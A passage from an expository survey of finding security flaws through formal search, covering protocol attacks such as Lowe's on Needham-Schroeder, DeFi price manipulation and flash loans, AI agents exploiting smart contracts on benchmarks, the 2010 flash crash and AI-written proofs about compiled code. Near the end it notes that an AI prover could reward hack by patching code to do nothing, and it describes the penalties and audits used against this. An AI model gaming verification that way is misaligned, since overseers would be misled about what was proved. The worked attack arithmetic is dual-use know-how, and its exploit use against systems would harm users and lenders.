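The repair adds Bob's name to message 6, which becomes {*Na*, *Nb*, Bob}Alice. When Mallory forwards this in step 4, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Mallory's, and stops.

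FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol, but the model allowed Alice and Bob only one run each. An attacker might learn more from several runs or from additional users. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. To pose as Alice, Mallory must learn *Nb* from Bob's reply, which only Alice can open, so Mallory must get Alice to accept it in some run. Because the reply contains Bob's name, she will accept it only if she is trying to talk to Bob. In that case Alice did start a session with Bob, and the specification holds.

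This proof depends on the five rules. Lowe notes that with cipher block chaining, a common encryption method, an attacker can sometimes cut an encrypted message into smaller valid ones. None of the rules allows that, so the proof does not apply to systems that encrypt this way.

### Why an earlier analysis accepted the protocol

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) had already analysed the protocol formally in *A Logic of Authentication*, which presented a logic for working out what each user is entitled to believe after each message. They concluded that Alice and Bob would each know the other's public key and share secrets they could use to identify themselves.

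They missed the attack partly because they studied only trustworthy participants, a limit they stated explicitly. Lowe's attack starts when Alice contacts a dishonest user. Dolev and Yao had included dishonest users in their adversary model six years earlier.

The other reason is how Burrows and colleagues translated the messages. Before applying the logic, the analyst rewrites each message as a statement of its intended meaning. They turned message 6 into a statement that *Nb* is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, but the real message contains two numbers and no mention of Bob. The translation therefore supplied the information that the protocol lacked and that Lowe's repair later added.

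The logic was still useful. It showed, for example, that the protocol works only if each user assumes that the server's message about the other's key is fresh, which is the weakness that Denning and Sacco had exploited. But the results depended heavily on the analyst's assumptions. In 1990 Dan Nessett constructed a protocol in which Alice sends a session key in a form that anyone can read. If an analyst assumes that Alice believes the key is good, they can use the logic to derive that Bob should believe so too. The logic's inventors replied that Alice could not sensibly believe this after publishing the key. Syverson and Cervesato judge that the example reveals no error in the logic, but shows where it relies on people to choose sensible assumptions. A search with an explicit attacker removes some of that reliance, because the computer works out what the attacker can learn.

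### Searching before and after release

Developers can use such a search while a design is still a draft. In *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) used the Tamarin tool to model the tenth draft of TLS 1.3, a new version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The draft met its main authentication goals, even with an unlimited number of sessions. They then added to the model a planned feature that would let a server ask a client to prove its identity later in a connection.

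With this feature, Tamarin found an attack similar to Lowe's. A client connects to a dishonest server, which opens its own connection to an honest server and makes the two connections look alike. When the honest server asks for proof of identity, the dishonest one passes the request to the client, which signs it. The honest server then accepts the dishonest one as the client. The group writing the standard confirmed the problem and made the signature cover more information about the connection. The repair only required changing a draft, because the final standard didn't come out until 2018.

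*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how Amazon's engineers used computer searches to find bugs in the designs of cloud services. They modelled the designs in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system may behave, and the models mostly deal with machines failing at awkward moments rather than with attackers. In the part of DynamoDB that keeps copies of data consistent, the search found three bugs. One could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries, and the shortest run that showed it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. In the storage service S3, a search found a bug in one design and then another in the first proposed fix.

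These results cover only what the engineers modelled and specified. In one Amazon project, the engineers had not checked that the system would keep making progress, so the search missed a bug that could stop it. The fault behind the 2025 DynamoDB outage was in the software that manages the database's addresses, so a model of how DynamoDB copies data could not have revealed it.

The computer search for flaws in the login standard FIDO UAF came after the standard was adopted. UAF replaces passwords with a device such as a phone. The server sends a random number called a challenge, the phone checks the user's face or PIN and signs the challenge, and the server checks the signature. The FIDO Alliance, whose members include Apple, Google and Microsoft, proposed the standard in 2013.

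Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues (2025) found in *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* that UAF does not reliably tie the signature to the connection on which the server sent the challenge. In some circumstances, an attacker can open a connection to a bank, pass the bank's challenge to a victim who is logging in elsewhere, and return the victim's signature to the bank. They compare this weakness directly to the one in Needham-Schroeder.

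UAF has a defence called channel binding, which adds information about the encrypted connection to what the phone signs. Golaszewski and colleagues note that the standard makes this defence optional, and that a server may carry on even when it cannot verify the binding. They also note that the available bindings identify only one end of a connection, so an attacker may be able to move a challenge between sessions that share that end. A newer binding identifies the particular session, but UAF does not support it.

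The researchers carried out the attack against eBay's open-source UAF server, a certified product without channel binding. They notified its maintainers in August 2023 and got no reply, and eBay seems to have abandoned the project. In September 2025, FIDO's website listed 508 certified UAF implementations. This number roughly indicates how many developers a change to the standard could affect, but not how many products are vulnerable, since each may handle binding differently.

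A group led by Feng had already analysed UAF formally in 2021, using a tool called ProVerif, and found several other attacks. They represented each encrypted connection by an identifier and assumed a function that tied messages to it, so their model could not show whether the bindings in the standard actually tie messages to connections. Burrows and colleagues had made much the same mistake when they added Bob's name in their translation.

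### When a search finds nothing

A search can miss an attack when the model is too large to search completely. The number of states grows steeply with each added component, which researchers call state explosion.

One remedy is to store sets of states as formulas instead of storing each state separately. A short formula such as "the first device is waiting" can stand for every state in which that is true, whatever the other devices are doing. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reports that this approach made it possible to analyse models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states. It works best when a system is highly regular.

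Their survey covers models that also assign probabilities to events. These models can represent an attacker who guesses, which the Dolev-Yao model rules out. Researchers have used them to study the Kaminsky attack, in which an attacker guesses identifiers to plant false entries in the internet's address system, and to estimate how well making the identifiers more random protects against it.

*Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017), a tutorial, shows that protocol security is undecidable when the number of sessions is unlimited. No program can give the right answer for every protocol in a finite time, even with faster computers and more compact storage. Some tools limit the number of sessions so that the search can finish, but they can miss attacks that need more sessions. ProVerif allows unlimited sessions by turning the protocol and the attacker into if-then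 rules and deriving what the attacker could learn, but it never stops on some protocols.

An unsuccessful search therefore means different things depending on how it ended. If it ran out of time or memory, the rest of the model may still contain an attack. If it covered every state of a limited model, there is no attack within that limit, and a separate argument such as Lowe's may extend the result to systems of any size. If a tool proves the specification for unlimited sessions, extra sessions will not help the attacker. Even then, the real system may have a flaw in something the model leaves out, as researchers found with the key-reinstallation attack on Wi-Fi.

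### Generating attacks automatically

Lowe's search used a specification about authentication and an attacker who controlled the whole network. Many internet protocols have other goals, such as keeping a connection open, and face weaker attackers. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (von Hippel, 2025) describes Korg, a tool that generates attacks in this wider setting.

The user supplies a protocol *P*, a specification *φ* that *P* satisfies when nobody attacks it, and a description of which messages the attacker can send and receive. Korg then looks for an attacker *A* such that *P* running together with *A* breaks the specification:

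*P* ∥ *A* ⊭ *φ*

To find an attack, Korg adds to the model a process that may send or receive any of the permitted messages at any time. The model checker Spin explores everything this process might do. If Spin finds a counterexample, Korg collects the process's moves into an attack program. Von Hippel proves that the method is sound and complete for the problems it covers, meaning that every attack it reports works in the model and that it will find an attack if the model has one.

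*From Natural Language to Verified Systems* (Nita-Rotaru, 2025), a talk about this work, lists four kinds of attacker. One knows only the addresses and ports of the two parties, another can read and send any packet, a third can replay packets it has seen, and a fourth can pose as a server with valid credentials. The research group used Korg on TCP, DCCP and SCTP, three protocols that carry data across networks, and found attacks on all three, most within seconds or minutes.

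Korg rediscovered CVE-2021-3772, a flaw in SCTP, which some telephone networks and browser-based calls use. When Alice and Bob have an open connection, an attacker who knows only their addresses and ports can send Alice a single packet containing a malformed request to start a connection, with Bob's address as the sender. Alice rejects the request by sending Bob an instruction to abort. In some implementations, this instruction carries the secret tag of the existing connection, so Bob accepts it and closes that connection.

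The group then modelled the repaired protocol and ran the search again. Korg found no attack, which proved that, for the ten properties in the specification, the repair worked and introduced no new flaw. Nita-Rotaru acknowledges that the repair could still allow an attack that those properties do not cover. The model also leaves out lost packets and the ordinary exchange of data.

Building the model also exposed ambiguities in the SCTP standard. The standard requires a computer to check the tag on each packet but is unclear about whether this check must come before the others. A model has to specify an order, so the group modelled both interpretations and found that one allowed an attack. A second ambiguity had the same consequence. The chair of the committee responsible for the standard confirmed both ambiguities.

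Networks can also lose, repeat or reorder messages, even without an attacker. *Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (Ginesin, von Hippel and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) presents a tool that searches for sequences of these faults that break a protocol. The user selects a channel and a limit *ℓ* on the number of faults. To model lost messages, Tofu adds a process that can pass or remove each message, with a counter that allows at most *ℓ* removals. Spin then tries every combination. If ten messages cross the channel and *ℓ* = 2, there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 ways to lose none, one or two of them.

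The limit is needed because no protocol can deliver anything if the network loses every message. But it also means that a protocol that passes a completed search with *ℓ* = 2 might still fail after three losses.

### Models written from documents

All these methods require someone to write a formal model, which takes time and expertise. In 2026, researchers described systems in which a language model does part of this work from a written description of the protocol.

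*Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (Fang, Liu and Xing, 2026) applies the idea to internet-connected household devices. Each manufacturer has its own procedure for linking a device to its owner's account or sharing it with a guest, so a model of one product helps little with the next. The paper's system, LL-Verifier, uses language-model agents to translate a description of the procedure and a security goal into a small modelling language called Les, whose grammar takes 27 lines. A conventional program then converts the result into a form that an existing model checker can search.

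Les restricts what the language model can write, because model checkers need clearly defined states and transitions. It also separates rules that always apply from rules that may or may not. For example, a trustworthy manufacturer's server can be modeled as always recording a new owner when it should. If a user is untrustworthy, the search has to consider them both carrying out a step and skipping it. This separation lets the researchers describe attackers much weaker than Dolev and Yao's, such as a user who can send only certain requests to a server.

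LL-Verifier found 35 flaws across 27 devices, including 30 that were previously unknown. Fang and colleagues used all 30 to attack real devices. These flaws affected 23 manufacturers, 14 of which acknowledged the reports and were preparing fixes. The organisation behind Matter, a shared standard for household devices, also acknowledged the findings.

The attacks on real devices matter because a language model may misread a document, and the search may then find an attack that works only in the formal model. Trying the attack on a device will reveal the mistake. A search that finds nothing is harder to verify, since the device may be secure or the language model may have added a check that the device does not make.

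In *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to catch such mistakes before the search. They point out that a generated model can run without errors and satisfy its specification while describing the wrong protocol. In their system, the language model fills in a structured form that lists each message, each check, the goals to prove, and what the attacker may do. A person reviews the form, and the system then generates a Tamarin model from it.

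A complex protocol can produce a long form, so the system ranks the entries by how urgently someone should review them:

priority = max(1 − evidence, 1 − consistency) × impact

"Evidence" measures how directly the original document supports an entry, "consistency" measures how well the entry fits with the others, and "impact" measures how much an error would affect the result. Suppose an entry has an evidence score of 0.4 and a consistency score of 0.9. If it describes a security check with an impact of 0.9, its priority is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it is a descriptive label with an impact of 0.2, its priority is 0.12. An entry with perfect scores for evidence and consistency gets a priority of zero, even if the language model gave it those scores by mistake. The system therefore runs automatic checks that can flag an entry for review whatever its scores, for instance if a user accepts a message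 before checking it.

The generated model may still fail to run, in which case the system can try to repair it automatically. A repair could weaken the attacker, since that may be the easiest way to make a proof succeed. Li and colleagues therefore record the attacker's abilities in the form the person has approved and instruct the system not to remove any of them during repairs.

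## Economic models of attacks on automated markets

The attackers in the protocol models break a rule, for instance by posing as Alice. On an automated market, an attacker may be able to take other people's money even though every program runs as written and every transaction is allowed. The flaw is that the rules make this profitable, so researchers model the attacker as someone who picks the most profitable sequence of permitted transactions. If the profit comes from the funds of people the system was meant to protect, the sequence is a counterexample to the claim that the system is secure.

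Most of this work concerns decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which smart contracts provide services such as trading and lending. These markets are unusually easy to model because balances on the blockchain are public and the same transactions in the same order always have the same result.

### A pool and a lender

Suppose a contract holds a pool of 100 units of token A and 10,000 units of token B. Anyone can swap one token for the other, and the contract sets the terms so that the two amounts always multiply to 1,000,000. Uniswap, a large exchange run by smart contracts, uses this rule. The price of B is the amount of A in the pool divided by the amount of B, so at the start one B costs 0.01 A.

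A second contract lends A and accepts B as collateral. It values the B at the pool's current price and lends 75% of that value. If the borrower never repays, the contract keeps the B. This looks safe because the collateral is worth a third more than the loan.

An attacker now swaps *d* units of A for B. Ignoring fees, the profit follows in four steps:

- The pool holds 100 + *d* of A, so it must hold 1,000,000/(100 + *d*) of B. The attacker receives the rest, which is 10,000*d*/(100 + *d*).
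- The price of B is now (100 + *d*)²/1,000,000.
- Multiplying these two results, the lender values the attacker's B at *d*(100 + *d*)/100.
- The lender pays out 75% of this, or 0.75*d* + 0.0075*d*².

The attacker keeps the loan and abandons the B. Subtracting the *d* units spent at the start gives

profit = *d*(0.0075*d* − 0.25)

| A swapped | Price of B afterwards | Loan | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
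| 20 | 0.0144 | 18 | −2 |
| 50 | 0.0225 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 150 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 450 | 250 |

The attack is profitable once *d* exceeds about 33.3. At *d* = 100, the lender has paid out 150 A for 5,000 B that were worth 50 A before the attack, so it has lost 100 A. Half of that goes to the attacker and half to whoever next sells B to the pool at the inflated price.

The formula grows without limit, but a lender can't lend more than it has. If the pool starts with *x* units of A, the attack breaks even at *d* = *x*/3, where the loan is also *x*/3. A lender with less than *x*/3 to lend is safe from this version of the attack, so a deeper pool protects lenders with more to lend. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026) derives general formulas for the cost of distorting such a price, including when a lender combines prices from several pools.

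Warp Finance, a lending service, had the flaw when it was attacked in December 2020. According to *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026), the service read the current price from a single Uniswap pool and ignored how much the pool held. The attacker gained about $7.8 million.

### Flash loans

The attacker in the example needs 100 A to start, and a real attack might need millions of dollars. A flash loan can supply this capital. A blockchain carries out a transaction either completely or not at all, so a contract can lend money on condition that the borrower repays it before the same transaction ends. If the borrower doesn't, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender therefore needs no collateral and has no reason to care who the borrower is.

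With a flash loan of 100 A, the attacker can make the swap, borrow 150 A against the B, repay the flash loan and keep the difference. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that the largest provider, Aave, charged a 0.09% fee and had more than $1 billion to lend in September 2020. At that rate, the profit falls only from 50 A to 49.91 A. If the plan fails, the attacker loses only the transaction fee. An adversary model for a DeFi contract therefore can't assume that attackers are short of money.

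*Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists attacks that used flash loans, including those that caused losses of $200 million at PancakeBunny in May 2021 and $182 million at Beanstalk Farms in April 2022. Not all the attacks on its list worked by distorting a price.

### Averaging the price over time

The lender in the example reads the price at a single moment. A common remedy is to use a time-weighted average. The pool keeps a running total *C*, to which it adds each price multiplied by how long that price lasted. As *ACon²* (2022) sets out, the average between times *t*₀ and *t*₁ is

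average price = (*C*₁ − *C*₀)/(*t*₁ − *t*₀)

If the attacker swaps and borrows within one transaction, the distorted price has lasted no time, so the average is still 0.01. The lender values the 5,000 B at 50 A and lends 37.5 A. An attacker who spent 100 A to buy the B and then abandons it as collateral loses 62.5 A.

If the attacker keeps the price at 0.04 for a fraction *w* of the averaging period, the average is 0.01 + 0.03*w* and the loan is 37.5 + 112.5*w*. The attack is profitable only if the loan exceeds 100, which requires *w* to be above about 0.56, or about 17 minutes of a 30-minute average. No flash loan lasts that long, so the attacker has to risk real money. Other traders can also buy B elsewhere for 0.01 and sell it to the pool for more, which pushes the price back down.

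Averaging makes the attack harder but not impossible. An attacker who swaps 1,000 A instead of 100 raises the price to 1.21 and needs to hold it there for only about three and a half minutes. *ACon²* attributes a loss at the lender Inverse Finance to a short averaging period, and adds that attackers can cut their costs by colluding with the miners who decide the order of transactions. *Ormer* (2024) cites several studies that found averages easier to manipulate than expected.

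A long averaging period causes a different problem, because the average lags behind the true price. If the true price of B suddenly halves, the lender will for a while lend 0.0075 A against each B, which is now worth 0.005 A. Borrowers can then profit by defaulting without manipulating anything.

### The attacks of February 2020

Qin and colleagues reconstructed two flash-loan attacks on bZx, a service for lending and for trading with borrowed money. In the attack of 18 February, the attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and spent 900 of it on sUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar, at two exchanges with small reserves. This raised the price of sUSD on those exchanges to about two and a half times its previous level, and bZx used their prices to value sUSD.

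The attacker then spent another 3,518 ETH on sUSD at a third market, where the price had not moved. One ETH bought about 268 sUSD there, and bZx would now lend one ETH for every 163 sUSD pledged, so each ETH spent at the third market let the attacker borrow about 1.65 ETH. The attacker borrowed 6,799 ETH from bZx, repaid the flash loan and kept 2,381 ETH. The lenders lost about 2,700 ETH.

Three days earlier, an attacker had used bZx itself to distort a price by borrowing from it to place a large bet against ETH. To set up the bet, bZx sold 5,638 ETH to a Uniswap pool that held only 2,818, and received about a third of the bitcoin tokens it should have. The attacker then sold other bitcoin tokens to the same pool at the inflated price, bought tokens back at lower prices over the next two days, and made a profit of 1,194 ETH.

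To find how much each attacker could have made, Qin and colleagues kept the order of the steps in each attack fixed and treated the amounts as unknowns. An optimiser then searched for the amounts that gave the highest final balance, subject to limits such as repaying the flash loan. The search took less than 13 milliseconds on average.

| Attack | Actual profit | Highest profit in the model |
|---|---|---|
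| 15 February 2020 | 1,194 ETH | 2,779 ETH |
| 18 February 2020 | 2,381 ETH | 6,324 ETH |

The researchers tested the results on a copy of the blockchain. For the 18 February attack, the best amounts earned 6,262 ETH, close to the model's figure, but the transaction needed more computation than Ethereum allowed in one block at the time. A version that would have fitted earned 4,167 ETH. For the earlier attack, the model's amounts did not work because the model only approximated the real contracts. The researchers instead found the largest workable bet by trial and error, and they tested only the first part of that attack.

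The optimiser shows how badly a known attack could have hurt the lenders, but it would not have revealed either attack in advance, because someone has to give it the attack's steps.

The 15 February attack also shows how hard it can be to separate a flaw in incentives from a bug. bZx had a check that should have cancelled the bet, but the code did not call it properly. The distinction mattered to Nexus Mutual, a fund that insured bZx users against faulty code but not faulty design. *Clockwork Finance* (Babel et al., 2021) reports that Nexus Mutual paid out after some debate, because bZx's designers had meant the code to make the check.

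### Searching for the largest profit

Babel and colleagues built a tool that looks for the steps as well as the amounts. It rests on a definition of what an attacker can take, called extractable value:

extractable value = the largest value of (final balance − starting balance) over all allowed sequences of transactions

The attacker in these models is usually the miner who assembles the next block of transactions. The miner can add new transactions and can reorder or leave out other people's, but can't alter those because their owners have signed them. No one else can do more than the miner, so an upper bound on the miner's profit also applies to everyone else's.

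Under this definition, a new contract is safe to add to a market if it raises the extractable value by no more than a small fraction *ε*. In the example, someone who swaps A for B and back gains nothing, so the extractable value of the pool alone is zero. Adding a lender with 150 A to lend raises it to at least 50 without any change to the pool's code, so the lender fails the test for every *ε*. Babel and colleagues point out that a contract's developers may not control its security, since somebody else can later deploy a contract that makes an attack profitable.

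Someone must first translate each contract into a formal model, which can be reused and combined with others. The user also supplies the pending transactions and templates for those the miner may add, with the amounts left open. The tool either proves that the miner's profit can't exceed a stated limit or produces a sequence of transactions whose profit exceeds it. The models omit some conditions under which a real contract would reject a transaction, so they allow some attacks that would fail in practice. The tool filters these out by running each attack on a copy of the blockchain, which takes about 39 milliseconds.

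In one test, the researchers gave the tool the state of two exchanges just before a trader made 76 ETH from the difference between their prices, and it found a way to make 123 ETH. They also asked what would have happened if Maker, a large lending service, had taken its prices from Uniswap, as many other projects did. A miner could have reordered real transactions to force the sale of borrowers' collateral, making about $543,000 in the blocks they examined.

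The tool also analysed a vote in which each token counts as one vote. It found that if *y* tokens back a proposal, *z* oppose it and a flash lender holds *x*, an attacker can pass the proposal when *x* > *z* − *y*. An attacker who stands to gain from the result can therefore borrow enough tokens to win and return them in the same transaction.

The number of possible orders limits the search. Nine transactions have 362,880 orders, which the tool can cover, but ten have more than 3.6 million. For blocks with ten or more relevant transactions, it tried 400,000 random orders. The method, which Babel and colleagues describe as exhaustive, covers only the contracts and transactions the user supplies. The tool can't generate a kind of transaction for which it has no template, such as one that creates a new contract.

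A proof can cover strategies that no one has listed. *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2025) defines this kind of profit in Lean and gives machine-checked proofs of upper limits on it for two types of DeFi contract. One proof shows that, in the paper's model of exchange pools, no strategy does better than a "sandwich" attack, in which the attacker buys just before another user's purchase and sells just after it. Suppose a user is about to swap 100 A for B in the example pool. An attacker who swaps 100 A first gets 5,000 B, the user then gets 1,667 B instead of 5,000, and the attacker sells the 5,000 B back for 180 A.

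*An Automated Analyzer for Financial Security of Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2022) describes a tool that generates both the model and the specification from a contract's code. The tool found 13 contracts with exploitable bugs, 10 of which other automated tools had apparently missed.

### AI agents that search for exploits

Since late 2025, researchers have also measured how well AI agents can carry out attacks. The agents work with the real contracts on a private copy of a blockchain, so nobody has to write a formal model first. They try to end with more money than they started with, which is much the same goal as in *Clockwork Finance*.

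Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, in December 2025. An agent has an hour to write a working exploit and starts with a million units of the blockchain's currency, so capital is no obstacle. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts.

Some of those attacks may have appeared in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, taking up to $4.6 million in simulated money. Two of the contracts accounted for 92% of the total, so the dollar figure reflects how much those two held more than the agents' general skill.

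In a harder test, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the search barely paid for itself. Both flaws were coding errors. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards also credited them with tokens. The other contract let anyone claim fees if the owner had not named a recipient, and a real attacker used this flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it. The test therefore shows that agents can find new ways to profit, but it doesn't show that they can find new flaws in incentives.

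Agents improved quickly after that. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 exploits from 2026, all more recent than the models' training data. Claude Mythos Preview reproduced all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money. Among Anthropic's models released since Opus 4.5, the total taken doubled about every 0.7 months, although a trend measured on 12 contracts could change a lot with a different 12.

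Repairing contracts may be harder than attacking them. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues' *CyberChainBench* (2026), which draws on 541 real incidents, the best scores were 43.7% for exploiting a flaw, 37.5% for detecting one and 23.4% for repairing one. The most profitable agent took $57.4 million in simulation, at a cost of $2.39 per case. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that EVMBench's creators concluded from their own benchmark that the main difficulty was discovering a flaw, rather than repairing it or writing the attack. The two benchmarks use different contracts and scoring, so this disagreement may not reflect a real difference in the agents.

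An exploit that works on a copy of the blockchain is strong evidence of a flaw, and is less likely to result from a modelling error than a counterexample from a formal model. But the contract may still be unsafe if an agent finds no exploit, because the agent's search is not limited to a defined set of possibilities that it can finish checking.

### The flash crash of May 2010

The bZx attackers chose their transactions to profit at the lenders' expense. Automated traders can also do damage together even when none of them is known to have planned it. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

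Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, published the official account that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. The official account says they then passed contracts around like a "hot potato", according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

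By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's safeguards then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

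*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) picks out a loop in this account: selling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. A small model shows when such a loop gets out of control. Suppose other traders exchange *V* contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute. Then

volume this minute = *V* + 0.09*k* × (volume last minute)

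The volume settles at about 1.1*V* if *k* = 1 and at about 1.8*V* if *k* = 5. If *k* is above 11.1, the volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The fund company could have found the loop beforehand by reading its program's rule, but not the value of *k*, which depends on how other traders respond.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted the official account. Waddell & Reed, which the press widely named as the seller, said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The data company Nanex argued that the seller never placed orders that would execute immediately at the prices on offer. Kirilenko and colleagues dispute this, citing a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the seller's orders were of this kind. Even Chilton, a CFTC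 commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". US authorities later prosecuted a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders in the same market, but people still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000, and their trading pattern did not change significantly as the price fell. An earlier version of the study concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official account drew on their preliminary analysis, so the study does not independently confirm that account.

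A 2008 model by Huang and Wang had shown that such a crash was possible. In the model, being constantly ready to trade is expensive, so the firms that usually buy from sellers keep too little capacity for a sudden rush of selling. A large enough sale can then crash the price without any bad news. This fits the 2010 crash, but the model did not predict when a crash would occur or identify the selling program as a danger.

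A 2007 model by Weill predicted more specifically that such firms would not add to their holdings while the price was dropping and would buy as it recovered. But Kirilenko and colleagues studied two groups of these firms and found that both bought as the price fell. They suggest that the mismatch may arise because investors in Weill's model can trade only through such firms, while E-mini investors can also trade directly with one another.

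## Attempted proofs about finished programs and trained networks

A model of a protocol or a market is a person's description of it, so even a complete search of the model can miss a mistake in the code. Researchers can reduce this risk by deriving the model from the finished product, such as a compiled program or the parameters of a trained network. They then try to prove that the product meets a specification. A successful proof shows that no input within the stated limits can violate the specification. When a proof gets stuck, examining the step that failed often leads researchers to an input that causes a violation.

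### What a stuck proof can reveal

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe a small library that reads a block of data in pieces. The library records the block's size, *cap*, and the position it has reached, *pos*. When a program asks for the next *len* bytes, the library takes three steps:

- If *pos* ≥ *cap*, it stops, because no data is left.
- If *len* > *cap*, it reduces *len* to *cap*.
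- It copies *len* bytes starting at *pos*, then adds *len* to *pos*.

The specification is that the library never reads past the end of the block, so each copy needs *pos* + *len* ≤ *cap*. After the first two steps, a prover can derive that *pos* < *cap* and *len* ≤ *cap*. These conditions imply the requirement for the first read, where *pos* is 0, but not for later reads, so the prover cannot complete the proof.

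The next step is to look for numbers that satisfy the facts available to the prover but break the requirement. With *cap* = 64, *pos* = 40 and *len* = 40, the copy runs to position 80, 16 bytes too far. A program can reach this state by asking for 40 bytes twice. An attacker might use the flaw to read somebody else's data, depending on what the computer stores next to the block.

The second step should have reduced *len* to *cap* − *pos*. With that repair, *pos* + *len* ≤ *cap* holds for every copy, and the new position is still at most *cap*, so the argument works for any number of reads.

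A proof can get stuck even when the program has no flaw. The statement may be true but need an argument that the prover has not found, or the specification may lack an assumption. For example, it may omit a library's rule that callers must not read a block they have already closed. Breaking that rule may cause a crash, but the caller is at fault. Running the real program on the suspected input will usually show whether the failure is real, but someone still has to decide where the fault lies.

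### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Formal verification requires a specification, which most open-source projects have never had. Many do have fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass generated bytes to a library and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on many projects. In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem published a study that used these tests as specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

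Lim and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A compiler turns the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, an openly published processor design. It also inserts checks that make the program crash if it uses memory wrongly.
2. Conventional software combines this program with a mathematical description of RISC-V instructions and of how Linux runs a program. It then generates the theorem, with no part written by hand.
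3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that instead.

The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places things in memory. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. Some fuzz tests also check results, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and crashing if the output differs from the original. A proof that such a test never crashes also proves that compression loses no data when the library is used as it is in the test.

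The study produced proofs for 239 fuzz tests. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). These bugs are good evidence that attempting proofs finds flaws that fuzzing had missed, but an AI agent that simply reads the code might have found many of them without a proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for logic errors, and the simplest worked best.

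Letting the prover change the program makes reward hacking possible, because the easiest way to prove that a program never crashes is to make it do nothing. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

The proofs, which nobody needs to read, total about 180 million lines. OpenNET gives a typical size of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The whole project took a few weeks, whereas people needed about twenty person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core that had taken two person-years to build. This comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it never crashes. Lim and colleagues also say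 that the cost of the AI model's output must fall before verification can become routine.

The researchers also tried some stronger specifications. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard for its format. In another experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it matched a formal description of Python. The researchers then compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all in known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these disagreements because it compared the new interpreter with the formal description, not with the standard interpreter.

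### What the no-crash theorems leave out

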